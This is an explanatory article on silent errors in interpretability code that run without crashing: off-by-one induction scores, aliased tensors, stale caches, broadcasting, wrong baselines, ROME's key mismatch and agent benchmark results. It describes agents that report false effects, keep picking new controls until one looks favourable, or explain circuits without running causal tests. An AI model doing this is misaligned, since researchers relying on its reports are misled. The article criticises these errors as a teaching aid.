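The sum stops before the last position because that position's key would fall in the second copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) uses the same key but includes the last position. The TransformerLens notebook also uses this key, measuring attention 49 places back for a repeated sequence of 50 tokens. Adding a start token doesn't change this distance because it shifts the query and the key equally.

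A Python reimplementation of the score in a small personal project used the key q - N, which in the example is position 1, the earlier B. A head that attends there detects that the current token has occurred before, which is a different mechanism. Copying the token at that position would predict B after B, but the sequence continues with C. Both versions of the formula pick valid positions and return a number between 0 and 1, so the program raised no error.

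The project had tests, and they passed. The author had written them to the same wrong specification, so they confirmed that the code measured attention to q - N. An agent that writes a function and its tests from one misreading of a definition will get the same reassurance. (The author doesn't mention whether an agent wrote any of this code.)

The author found the mistake about two hours after release, while writing an explanation of the formula for the next version. The worked example had the head at position N + 1, having "just seen" the first token of the sequence, and gave position 1 as its target. The code gave the same target, but the author couldn't tell whether position 1 was the earlier copy or the token after it, and went back to the definition. The example suggests that the error came from confusing two meanings of q. The formula q - N gives the right key when q is the position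 the model is about to predict, but in the attention array q is the position the head attends from, so the key is one too low.

The definition's wording is easy to misread. Olsson and colleagues explain that the head attends to the token that induction suggests will come next, which is C in the example. But their formal definition refers to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". Read literally, this is the A before the earlier B, at q - N - 1. An older version had "preceded by the current token", which does pick out C. The change log lists the September 2022 replacement of that wording as a correction. A researcher's post, *some common confusion about induction heads*, describes the score as attention to the first occurrence of the current token, which is at q - N, the key used in the faulty code. An agent working from these descriptions could choose any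 of three positions.

With the corrected formula, the project ran ten trials on GPT-2 Small. The five heads that earlier work had identified as induction heads took the first five places:

| Head | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.93 |
| Layer 7, head 10 | 0.90 |
| Layer 6, head 9 | 0.89 |
| Layer 5, head 1 | 0.86 |
| Layer 7, head 2 | 0.81 |
| Layer 10, head 7 (next in the ranking) | 0.55 |

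The faulty version also came with a claim to have recovered "5/5" of the published heads. The author has shown no scores from it, so it's unclear whether a run produced that figure or what counted as recovering a head. The corrected scores limit what such a run could have found, because a head's attention from any one position adds up to 1. A head that gives 0.81 to the right token has only 0.19 left for all the others. With the wrong key, each of the five heads could have scored at most a little over 0.2. They might still have ranked highest if every other head scored even lower, but any head that attended mostly to the earlier copy would have scored higher.

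The author then ablated the five heads and compared the damage with that from control heads, and also added a test for this mistake. The test passes only if an artificial attention pattern with all its weight on q - N scores zero.

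## How do caching mistakes and silent shape errors change the numbers?

A patch can reach the right layer and token and still insert the wrong numbers. Patching code stores activations from one run for use in another, then subtracts and averages scores across prompts. Python usually runs both steps as long as the array sizes are compatible.

### Stored activations that change later

The line `saved = output` doesn't copy an activation. Both names refer to the same tensor, so an in-place edit to one also changes the other. The guide for AI agents from NNsight, a library for reading and editing activations, lists this among its "critical gotchas". The guide's faulty example saves a GPT-2 layer's output as `before`, sets the output to zero in place and saves it again as `after`, so both variables contain zeros. An agent that subtracts one from the other gets exactly 0 and may conclude that the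 ablation changed nothing. Saving a copy with `clone()` before the edit fixes the problem.

Shared memory can also create an effect. Here an agent adds the stored vector for "France" to the residual stream at three strengths:

```python
direction = clean[0, pos]        # shares memory with the stored tensor
for strength in [1, 2, 3]:
    direction *= strength        # changes the stored tensor too
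    print(metric_after_adding(direction))
```

Each pass multiplies the result of the previous one, so the actual strengths are 1, 2 and 6. If each unit of strength raises the logit difference by 0.1, the loop prints increases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent might report a threshold between strengths 2 and 3. The stored vector also ends up six times too long, which affects every later patch that uses it.

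The mistake can appear on one computer and not on another. Code often stores `output.detach().cpu()`. The `detach()` call doesn't copy the numbers, and `cpu()` copies them only if they are on another device, such as a graphics card. The same script can therefore store safe copies on a server with a graphics card and shared tensors on a laptop without one.

### A cache file from another experiment

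Running a large model over many prompts takes time, so a script may save the activations to disk:

```python
path = f"cache_{model_name}.pt"
if os.path.exists(path):
    clean = torch.load(path)
else:
    clean = run_and_store(model, prompts)
    torch.save(clean, path)
```

The file name identifies the model but not the prompts. Suppose the agent moves on from the France/Germany experiment to Italy and Spain. The file already exists, so the code loads it, patches the vector for "France" into "The capital of Spain is", and measures logit(Rome) minus logit(Madrid). In an early layer, the correct patch would give an E close to 1. The vector for "France" favors neither Rome nor Madrid, so the metric might end up at 0. If the clean and corrupted scores are again +3.0 and -1.0, E is 0.25, and the agent reports that the mechanism is much weaker for Italy.

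If the code names cached activation files after the model, and uses the name "llama" for both a base model and its fine-tuned version, the second run loads the first run's activations. The measured difference between the two models is then exactly 0 at every layer, and the agent concludes that fine-tuning left the activations unchanged.

If a probing script uses this code for both the training and test sets, and the file includes the labels, it tests the probe on its own training data. Accuracy may then be close to 100% even if the probe has only memorised the examples.

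The library version can also affect a model's outputs. In the forum post *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a user reports that a small GPT-2 model gave different outputs for the same input under different versions of Hugging Face's library. A safer cache file name would include the model's revision, the library version and a hash of the prompts (a short code that changes whenever the prompts do).

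Shared files also weaken replication. Goodfire recommends giving several agents the same open-ended question and treats agreement between them as a useful signal. But if the agents work in one folder and load the same faulty cache, they may agree because their results contain the same error.

### Clean and corrupted caches swapped

The Paris/Berlin experiment puts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. An agent can easily pass the two caches to a function in the wrong order, and they have the same shapes, so nothing crashes. The result depends on what else the code swaps:

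| Swapped | What the patched run contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the caches | Corrupted prompt, corrupted activations | E = 0 everywhere |
| Only the prompts | Clean prompt, clean activations | E = 1 everywhere |
| Caches and prompts | Clean prompt, corrupted activations | E = 1 where the patch does nothing, and near 0 where it matters most |
| Only the two reference scores in the formula | Corrupted prompt, clean activations | E becomes 1 - E |

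Swapping only the caches erases every effect, because the patch overwrites each activation with an identical one. Swapping the prompts as well is more likely to produce a false finding. The run then starts at +3.0 and stays there after a patch at "The" or "capital", since those tokens are the same in both prompts. The formula gives E = 1 for a value of 3.0, so the agent sees full restoration at tokens that contain no information about the country.

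Swapping the two reference scores replaces E with 1 - E, which can go unnoticed in a small test. In the first worked example, the patched run scored 1.0, which gave E = 0.5, so the swap would not change the result. A patch with a true E of 0.1 would come out at 0.9.

### Variables left over in a notebook

A notebook keeps the model and an agent's variables in memory between attempts. Goodfire says the biggest lesson from its work with research agents was to give them access to notebooks. A script may run for several minutes and then hit a trivial error just after loading the model, so the agent has to start it again. In a notebook, the agent can fix and re-run only the cell that failed. Goodfire also found that agents writing scripts tend to leave behind near-duplicate files with names like `run_analysis_new.py`. A notebook keeps the code, results and notes in one place, which helps people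 check the work. Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck.

In a notebook, a variable can outlast the experiment it belongs to. Suppose the agent starts on Italy and Spain, and the cell that should store the new clean activations crashes. The agent gets distracted by another problem and then runs the patching cell. A new script would stop at the missing variable, but in the notebook `clean` still contains the activations for France, so the patching cell uses those and raises no error.

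The patching function in TransformerLens' demo notebook looks up a variable called `clean_cache` each time it runs, instead of receiving the cache as an argument. That works in the demo, which has only one such cache. If an agent copied the function into a longer session, the function would use whichever cache was last assigned to that name, which could be the wrong one.

Re-running a cell can also change its result. Consider a cell that removes the start token from a prompt:

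```python
tokens = tokens[:, 1:]
```

After one run, "France" is at index 3. If the agent fixes a typo further down in the cell and reruns the cell, the line also removes "The", and index 3 becomes "is". A sweep over layers then gives the same misleading curve for "France" as miscounting the start token would.

Some leftover state stays on the model itself, such as hooks that nobody removed. NNsight can also edit a model in place, which affects every later run until someone calls `clear_edits()`. An agent that switches off a layer this way in one experiment may compute its next "clean" scores with that layer still off.

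Stale activations usually weaken an effect because they don't fit the new prompts, but stale results can create one. For example, if an agent repeats a sweep on a second model and the sweep crashes, the plotting cell can draw the `results` array left over from the first model. The two plots then match to the last decimal place, which should make a reader suspicious, but the agent reports that both models use the same mechanism.

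The saved notebook may not show any of this. If the agent deletes the cell that defined a variable, the variable stays in memory, but a reader can no longer see where it came from. Restarting the notebook and running every cell in order exposes the problem, but it requires loading the model again. An agent can reload the model less often by keeping only the model in memory and putting each experiment in a function that creates its own caches, though it would still have to clear any hooks and edits.

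### A subtraction that compares every prompt with every other

Correct activations can still lead to a wrong result when the code combines the scores. PyTorch can subtract arrays of different shapes through broadcasting, which stretches an axis of length 1 to match the other array. This is convenient for subtracting one number from a whole list, but it can also pair unrelated scores.

Suppose an agent runs two prompts, and they score 1 and 3 both with and without the patch, so the patch has changed nothing. The patched scores have shape [2], a plain list, but the unpatched scores have shape [2, 1], a column with two rows. This can happen because `logits[:, -1, paris]` returns a list, while the extra brackets in `logits[:, -1, [paris]]` make it return a column.

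```python
patched   = torch.tensor([1., 3.])        # shape [2]
unpatched = torch.tensor([[1.], [3.]])    # shape [2, 1]
diff = patched - unpatched                # shape [2, 2]
```

PyTorch stretches the list downwards and the column sideways, then subtracts every unpatched score from every patched score:

| | Patched score 1 | Patched score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched score 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unpatched score 3 | -2 | 0 |

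Only the two zeros compare a prompt with itself. The other two entries show how much the prompts differ from each other. The mean absolute difference, which ignores minus signs, counts them as effects:

$$\frac{|0| + |2| + |-2| + |0|}{4} = 1.0$$

The plain mean doesn't, because they cancel:

$$\frac{0 + 2 - 2 + 0}{4} = 0$$

An agent that prints the plain mean correctly reports no effect. An agent that prints the mean absolute difference reports that the patch moved the score by 1.0 on average. The plain mean stays correct for any number of prompts, even when the patch works. If p_j is the patched score of prompt j and u_i is the unpatched score of prompt i, then

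$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j - u_i) = \bar{p} - \bar{u}$$

where the bars denote averages. This is the same number that a correct prompt-by-prompt subtraction would give.

Adding more prompts doesn't remove the false effect. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the mean absolute difference settles at about 2.3 for a patch that does nothing. In a sweep over layers, every ineffective patch gets this value, and the agent may report that the information is spread evenly through the network. With a single prompt, the shapes are [1] and [1, 1], so there is only one pair to compare and the result is correct, which means an agent that tests its code on one prompt before running a hundred will miss the bug.

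The mean absolute difference is a reasonable measure, and NNsight's guide uses it in an ablation example where the two arrays have the same shape. It detects a patch that raises one prompt's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2, which the plain mean would miss. Printing both summaries is useful, but it can't distinguish a real effect from a broadcasting error, since either could produce a plain mean of 0 and a large mean absolute difference. Checking the shape of `diff` can distinguish them, because two prompts should produce two differences, and a shape assertion can do this automatically.

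Broadcasting can also affect the patch itself. Suppose the agent runs eight corrupted prompts at once, each with its own pair of countries, but has stored clean activations only for France. PyTorch writes the "France" vector into all eight. If E is 1 for the matching prompt and 0.25 for each of the others, the average is about 0.34, which makes a strong effect look weak.

### Heads mixed with positions

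Libraries arrange the same activations differently. TransformerLens stores head outputs in the order batch, position, head, then the numbers within each head. The Llama code in *Annotated LLama* puts the heads before the positions. To convert from one to the other, code has to swap two axes. An agent may reshape the array instead, which gives the right shape with the wrong contents:

```python
# z has shape [1, 6, 12, 64]: 6 tokens, 12 heads
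right = z.transpose(1, 2)          # shape [1, 12, 6, 64]
wrong = z.reshape(1, 12, 6, 64)    # shape [1, 12, 6, 64]
```

Reshaping leaves the numbers in their original order and only cuts them into new groups. The original order goes through all twelve heads at the start token, then all twelve at "The", and so on. With six tokens, each new "head" contains six consecutive vectors, or half of the heads at one token:

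| Label in the code | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Heads 0 to 7 | All twelve heads at the start token, "The", "capital" and "of" |
| Head 8 | Heads 0 to 5 at "France" |
| Head 9 | Heads 6 to 11 at "France" |
| Head 10 | Heads 0 to 5 at "is" |
| Head 11 | Heads 6 to 11 at "is" |

If the agent patches each "head" in turn and reshapes the array back, E is exactly 0 for heads 0 to 7 in every layer, because the two prompts are identical up to "of". Only heads 8 to 11 can have an effect. The agent may report that the last four heads of each layer handle the country, when the pattern actually reflects the order of numbers in memory. A test that only reshapes the array and then reverses the reshape, without an edit in between, will pass because it returns the original array.

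A longer prompt would expose the error, because a real head's number doesn't depend on prompt length. With 33 tokens and the same ending, "France" and "is" would both fall inside "head 11", and the other eleven heads would have no effect.

### Averaging over the wrong axis

An attention pattern has two token axes of equal length. In the TransformerLens notebook, the pattern for a 33-token text has shape [12, 33, 33], with axes for the head, the token that attends and the token that receives attention. To measure how much attention each token receives, the code should average over the tokens that attend, with `pattern.mean(dim=1)`. If it uses `dim=2` instead, it averages the attention that each token gives out. Those weights always add up to 1, so the result is 1/33, or about 0.03, for every token and every head. The agent might conclude that the model attends to all tokens equally, but any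 transformer would give the same numbers.

Swapping the two indices erases an effect in a similar way. In the Paris/Berlin example, `pattern[head, 5, 4]` is the attention from "is" to "France". The reverse, `pattern[head, 4, 5]`, is always 0 because no token can attend to a later one.

Averaging over the wrong axis can also create a false trend. Suppose the agent tests twelve prompts on a twelve-layer model and stores the effects in a 12 by 12 table, with one row per prompt. To get the effect of each layer, the agent should average down the columns. If it averages along the rows instead, it gets the effect for each prompt, which is also a list of twelve numbers. If the agent had sorted the prompts from famous countries to obscure ones, a plot labelled "effect by layer" might then show a smooth decline that reflects the model's knowledge of each country.

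### When output[0] means the first prompt

After the switch from tuples to bare tensors that Dumas reported in Hugging Face's library, an intervention may reach only part of a batch. The release notes for that version, Hugging Face's *transformers 4.54.0*, describe a refactor of how models output hidden states and attention weights. But the list of breaking changes has six entries, and none of them mentions what a layer returns. The newer documentation does show the change. In Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, the example model passes each layer's result directly to the next layer:

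```python
for layer in self.layers:
    hidden_states = layer(hidden_states, **kwargs)
```

With a bare tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt instead of the whole batch. The consequences depend on how the agent writes the rest of the line:

| Code | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a bare tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Ablates the layer for every prompt | Ablates it for the first prompt only |
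| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Ablates the final token of every prompt | Zeroes one coordinate of each token in the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Ablates the final token of every prompt | Crashes, because the array has only two axes |

The last two lines do the same thing in the old version, but in the new one the extra colon turns a silent error into a crash.

Suppose ablating a layer lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on each of eight prompts. If the layer returns a bare tensor instead of a tuple, `output[0][:] = 0` zeroes the activations for only the first prompt, so the measured average drop is 0.25. An agent that first tested the code on one prompt would have seen the correct drop of 2.0, and might then conclude that the effect doesn't generalise.

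The same line can also make a useless circuit look good, as a hook that does nothing can. If the ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0 but is applied to only one prompt in eight, the average is still 2.625, and the circuit appears to preserve 87.5% of the model's performance.

Agents may also be following out-of-date instructions. NNsight's guide for agents treats the output of a GPT-2 layer as a tuple, and its first example contains `output[0][:] = 0`. The description of version 0.8.4, which NNsight released in November 2026, says that this output is now a plain tensor and uses `output[:] = 0`. Attention modules still return a tuple, so deleting every `[0]` would be wrong too, although assigning to a tuple in this way at least causes a crash. A hook that has to work with both formats can check which one it has received:

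```python
hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
```

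## How does a mismatched baseline create an effect?

A patch can insert the right numbers in the right place and still appear to do something it doesn't, because every effect is a difference from a baseline. In the Paris/Berlin experiment the baseline is the corrupted run's score of -1.0, so a patch that does nothing gives E = 0. Now suppose the code takes its corrupted score from other prompts, on which the model scored -2.0. The same patch then gives

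$$E = \frac{-1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{1.0}{5.0} = 0.2$$

and the agent reports that this activation restores a fifth of the gap.

The size of the error depends on the true effect. Let c be the clean score, b the right corrupted score and b' the wrong one. The reported effect E' is then

$$E' = f + (1 - f)E, \qquad f = \frac{b - b'}{c - b'}$$

Here f is 0.2, so a true effect of 0.5 becomes 0.6, but a true effect of 1 stays at 1. Patching the last layer at the final token therefore still gives exactly 1, and an agent that relies on that value to check its code won't notice the error. A sweep over positions reveals it, because E is 0.2 even at "The" and "capital", where it should be 0. An agent that patches only the country's token doesn't compute those values.

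A baseline that is too high hides effects instead. If the code uses 0.0 as the baseline in place of -1.0, a patch that raises the metric from -1.0 to 0.0 has a true E of 0.25 but a reported E of 0. A patch that does nothing gets -0.33, as if the clean activation had pushed the model towards "Berlin". A wrong clean score only changes the size of an effect, so it can't create one where there is none, but it can still mislead. If the code uses a clean score of 1.0 in place of 3.0, a patch that restores half the gap appears to restore all of it.

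### How two runs come to differ

The formula assumes that the patch is the only difference between the corrupted and patched runs. The easiest way to break this assumption is to compute the baseline once and reuse it after something else has changed.

| What differs | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The baseline averages over all prompt pairs, the patched run only over those the model answers correctly |
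| Numerical precision | One run uses 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit numbers |
| Padding | The baseline run takes one prompt at a time; the patched run pads a batch and omits the mask that hides the padding |
| Model copy | The agent reloads the model between runs, and one copy is fine-tuned or still has a hook attached |
| Number of examples | The prompt contains five worked examples in one run and ten in the other |
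| Type of ablation | The code zeroes the head under test but replaces the control heads' outputs with averages |

A mismatch in numerical precision usually matters least. A tutorial for Penzai, a library for building and inspecting neural networks, loads a model whose weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but sets it to compute activations in 32 bits. A baseline computed from the same weights without that setting would differ slightly. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding two logits of that size can shift their difference by up to 0.125. A shift that large changes E by about 0.03 when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4.0, but when the gap is only 0.3, it can give a patch with no effect an E of about 0.3.

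The number of examples can matter far more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested whether Llama-3-8B could recognise sequences of letters such as "X H X H" from examples in the prompt. The intact model was right 67.3% of the time with five examples and 91.3% with ten. If an agent's baseline used ten examples and its ablated run used five, an ablation that did nothing would seem to lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. In the ten-example test, removing the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, so the false effect would look plausible.

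Mixing types of ablation can also create a false effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, with no reason to be neutral, so it repeats its main experiments with averages. In one hobbyist's experiment on the model Gemma-2-2B, zeroing an attention head cut the activity of a feature that detects repeated words by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised that activity by 7%. The researcher had already half-drafted a report of the first result as a clean one-head circuit. Choosing between the two ablations is a question of method, not a bug. But a script that zeroed the head under test and replaced the control heads' outputs with their averages would have a bug, which would have made three of the four heads in the researcher's table look special.

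### Comparing with somebody else's number

An agent may also take its baseline from a published paper. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such a number means little without the settings used to measure it. They re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the other person's name. The researchers who discovered the circuit had ablated everything outside it and found that 87% of the logit difference remained.

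Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, lowered the score. When the ablation used average activations, the score rose with the number of prompts in the average. An agent that finds a new circuit, tests it by ablating connections and gets 95% may report an improvement on the published 87%, although the old circuit might score above 95% on the same test.

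The order of two arithmetic steps matters as well. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the logit differences, then divide | 2.0 / 2.05 = 98% |
| Divide for each prompt, then average | (75% + 1,000%) / 2 = 538% |

The original work on the name circuit averaged over prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they divided for each prompt first, and some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

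Miller and colleagues also found a mismatch that made three circuit-finding algorithms look worse than they were. An earlier comparison had run the algorithms on small transformers with known circuits, including one for the "x"-fraction task. The algorithms replaced activations with those from other prompts, but the reference circuit included a connection that matters only when activations are set to zero. That connection carries the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt, so replacing its activations with those from another prompt changes nothing. The algorithms were marked wrong for omitting it. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that matched the type of ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

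### Which components make a fair control?

Removing any five heads usually harms a model somewhat, so an ablation experiment needs the harm from removing other heads as a second baseline. The GPT-2 project with the off-by-one induction score shows how much the choice of those other heads matters. After correcting the score, the project's author zeroed sets of heads and measured the model's loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence.

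| Heads ablated | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | |
| Five induction heads, in layers 5 to 7 | 5.31 | 643% |
| Five other heads, in layers 8, 9 and 11 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Heads in layers 0 to 2, the first control the author tried | about 4.7 | 553% |

The induction heads matter 23 times as much as the later heads but only about 1.2 times as much as the early heads. An agent that used the early heads as its control would probably report that the induction heads were nothing special.

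The early heads are a bad control because the induction heads depend on them. Olsson and colleagues explain that a single head computes its attention from just two tokens, the one it attends from and the one it attends to. An induction head can therefore only find the token that followed an earlier "A" if that token's vector records that "A" came before it, and a head in an earlier layer has to write that record. Ablating the early layers breaks the same mechanism at an earlier step, and also disrupts much else that later layers depend on.

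The replacement control errs in the other direction. All five of its heads come after the induction heads, so removing them can't change the induction heads' input, and fewer layers depend on their output. The author also picked them after seeing the first control fail. The reason for the change was sound, but an agent working in a loop can find a reason to discard any inconvenient control. If it keeps choosing new controls until removing one does little damage, almost any five heads will look important by comparison.

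Crosbie and Shutova used a stricter rule, drawing one random control head from the same layer for each induction head they ablated. In the letter task with ten examples, removing 1% of heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 85.9% when they removed control heads, and to 59.7% when they removed induction heads. In the GPT-2 project, the same rule would draw two other heads from layer 5, one from layer 6 and two from layer 7, which allows 22,275 control sets. An agent could fix the rule in advance, ablate a hundred of these sets and report how many did as much damage as the induction heads.

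A random control drawn with `random.sample(all_heads, 5)` can include the heads under test. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so about one draw in six would include at least one of the five induction heads. This overlap makes the control look more damaging than it should.

Heads that only partly share the property are harder to deal with. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied induction heads alongside function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Ablating the top induction heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads, but some of those induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Their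 tasks and models differ from Crosbie and Shutova's, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it gives another possible explanation.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) applied an exclusion to the control group instead. It ablated heads that scored above 85% on a measure of how well they encode context, and drew random controls only from heads that scored 55% or lower. This cleanly separates heads that have the property from heads that don't, but it probably also makes the contrast larger than if the controls were drawn from all the remaining heads, so readers need to know both thresholds.

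Sometimes an intervention also changes the baseline. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve it. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the difference grows to 0.6, even though the model predicts both tokens less well. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. An agent that prints only the difference would report that the ablated heads suppress in-context learning.

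### Two versions of one vector in ROME

A mismatch can remain in published code for years. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model, such as who is president of the United States, by altering one weight matrix in one MLP. Many researchers adopted it, including some in interpretability.

In January 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, got slowly worse as they used ROME to edit one fact after another. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit left it unable to do ordinary language tasks or recall the earlier edits. To test whether the damage had simply built up, they took each edit that had caused a collapse and applied it alone to a fresh model. The model still collapsed,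 and its weights moved about 400 times as far as in a normal edit. They called such edits "a fundamental limitation of ROME". The test ruled out a build-up of damage, but it couldn't show whether the fault was in the method or its code, because they had used the default implementation throughout.

In March, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the method's mathematics, found none and turned to the code. ROME treats the weight matrix W as a lookup table. The key k_e is a vector that represents the subject of the fact, and the value v_e is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The method adds this update to W:

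$$\Delta = (v_e - W k_e)\,\frac{k_e^T C^{-1}}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The matrix C summarises the keys of ordinary text and helps keep the edit from changing other facts. Multiplying the update by k_e makes the fraction 1 and leaves v_e - W k_e, so the edited matrix returns exactly v_e for that key.

To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME computes k_e as an average over several copies of the prompt with random text in front. Let k_o be the key from the original prompt alone. The published code used both:

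$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_e - W k_o)\,\frac{k_e^T C^{-1}}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

The same cancellation now works for k_o, so the edited model gives the new answer to the original prompt, which is the prompt the standard test uses. In 5,000 edits of GPT-J, each on a fresh copy, the faulty code succeeded 99.92% of the time. Its overall score was 89.3, compared with 92.2 when the averaged key was used throughout. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, the faulty code scored slightly higher, at 89.35 compared with 89.18.

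The problem is in the denominator, because comparing a key with itself always gives a positive number, but comparing two different keys can give almost zero. If we leave out C and use two-number keys with k_e = (1, 0), the correct denominator is 1. When k_o is (0.9, 0.3), the code divides by 0.9, which does little harm. When k_o is (0.004, 1), it divides by 0.004, and the update is about 250 times too large.

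Using one version of the key throughout removed the sudden collapses. These are the scores after 5,000 edits in a row on GPT-J:

| Key in the code | New fact preferred | Also when rephrased | Related facts intact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (original code) | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Averaged key throughout | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| Original-prompt key throughout | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

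Yang, Sun and colleagues had found the same inconsistency independently, and their June 2024 paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, explained why only certain facts triggered the collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of these facts had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its vector is quite unlike those of later tokens. With random text in front, the subject is no longer first, so the two keys point in very different directions. For GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in these cases and 9.60 in normal ones. Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not collapse because their tokenizers add a start token. When Yang and colleagues removed it, these models collapsed too.

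They also found that using the averaged key throughout kept GPT-2 XL from collapsing, but only 5% of the edits that had caused collapse now succeeded, compared with more than 90% of normal ones. These edits failed because they were stored under a key that the original prompt doesn't produce. Adding random text in front of the test prompt raised success to 100%, although only 17% of these edits worked on rephrased prompts. So the code caused the collapse, but the method as designed still has difficulty when the subject comes first in the prompt.

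Performance on other tasks still declined slowly after many edits, as *Rebuilding ROME* acknowledges, and later work attributes this to the method. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, blame overfitting to the edited facts and steady growth of the edited matrix. By controlling both, they made 10,000 edits in a row without loss on other tasks. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop behind that growth. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, proved that for methods that ignore earlier edits, as ROME does, the upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits, even if the code is correct.

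The original bug is still in EasyEdit, a popular editing library. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used the library's ROME method to teach GPT-2 XL that China is on the continent of Antarctica. "China" was a single token at the start of the prompt, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. The corrected version, which EasyEdit offers separately as R-ROME, caused no collapse. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which tests a way to reverse edits, also reports that ROME can push perplexity into the tens of millions.

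An agent that installs such a library and picks "ROME" as the baseline for a new editing method may therefore be comparing the method with a buggy implementation. If the new method scored 75 after 5,000 edits on GPT-J, it would be more than 17 points above the original code but 5 points below the corrected version.

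## How often do agents make these errors, and why are the results believed?

Humans wrote the ROME bug, and it stayed in published code for about two years before anyone reported it. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents make silent errors of this kind in interpretability code. Bai and colleagues count the failures they found by re-running agents' projects, but those counts don't give that frequency. Other researchers have recorded how often agents' code crashes, graded whole projects, or measured silent errors in other fields.

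### Crashes on known circuits

The most detailed figures on crashes come from AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark on which Khan and colleagues tested HyVE. It consists of 84 small transformers with circuits that are known by design, and these circuits contain 163 components for the agent to explain. For each component, the agent picks one of five role labels and writes a short description. It then works out what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

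| Model running HyVE | Code runs without an error | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 74% | 63% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 79% | 75% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 76% | 83% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 62% | 67% | 25% | 0.71 |

The last column shows human ratings, for 17 components, of whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code almost always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

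Common causes of failure included wrong tensor shapes, misuse of TransformerLens or of HyVE's helper functions, and miscounting positions because of the start token. All of these mistakes can also occur without raising an error. In HyVE's set-up, every sequence begins with a start token, but the function that decodes the model's output omits it. For the input "c x a", the letter "x" is therefore at index 2 in the activations and at index 1 in the decoded output. An agent that finds "x" at index 1 of the output and patches index 1 of the activations edits "c" instead, and the code still runs. If the agent makes the opposite mistake with the last letter, it looks for index 3 in an output that has only three entries. The code then crashes, which lowers the success rate in the table, whereas the mistaken edit to "c" does not.

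The other columns don't reveal silent errors either, because an agent can reach the right explanation without a working experiment. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, so HyVE ran no causal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still labelled 73% of components correctly, down from 79%. Claude Code, which skipped causal tests in about half of its tasks, described about 77% of tasks correctly, the same as HyVE.

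An explanation can be wrong even when the code has no bugs. In the circuit that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one attention head averages over all the tokens so far. HyVE wrongly reported that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. It planned to test this by replacing the head's output with an average and looking for damage. That damage would occur whichever way the head attends, so the test would not have exposed the mistake even if the code were correct.

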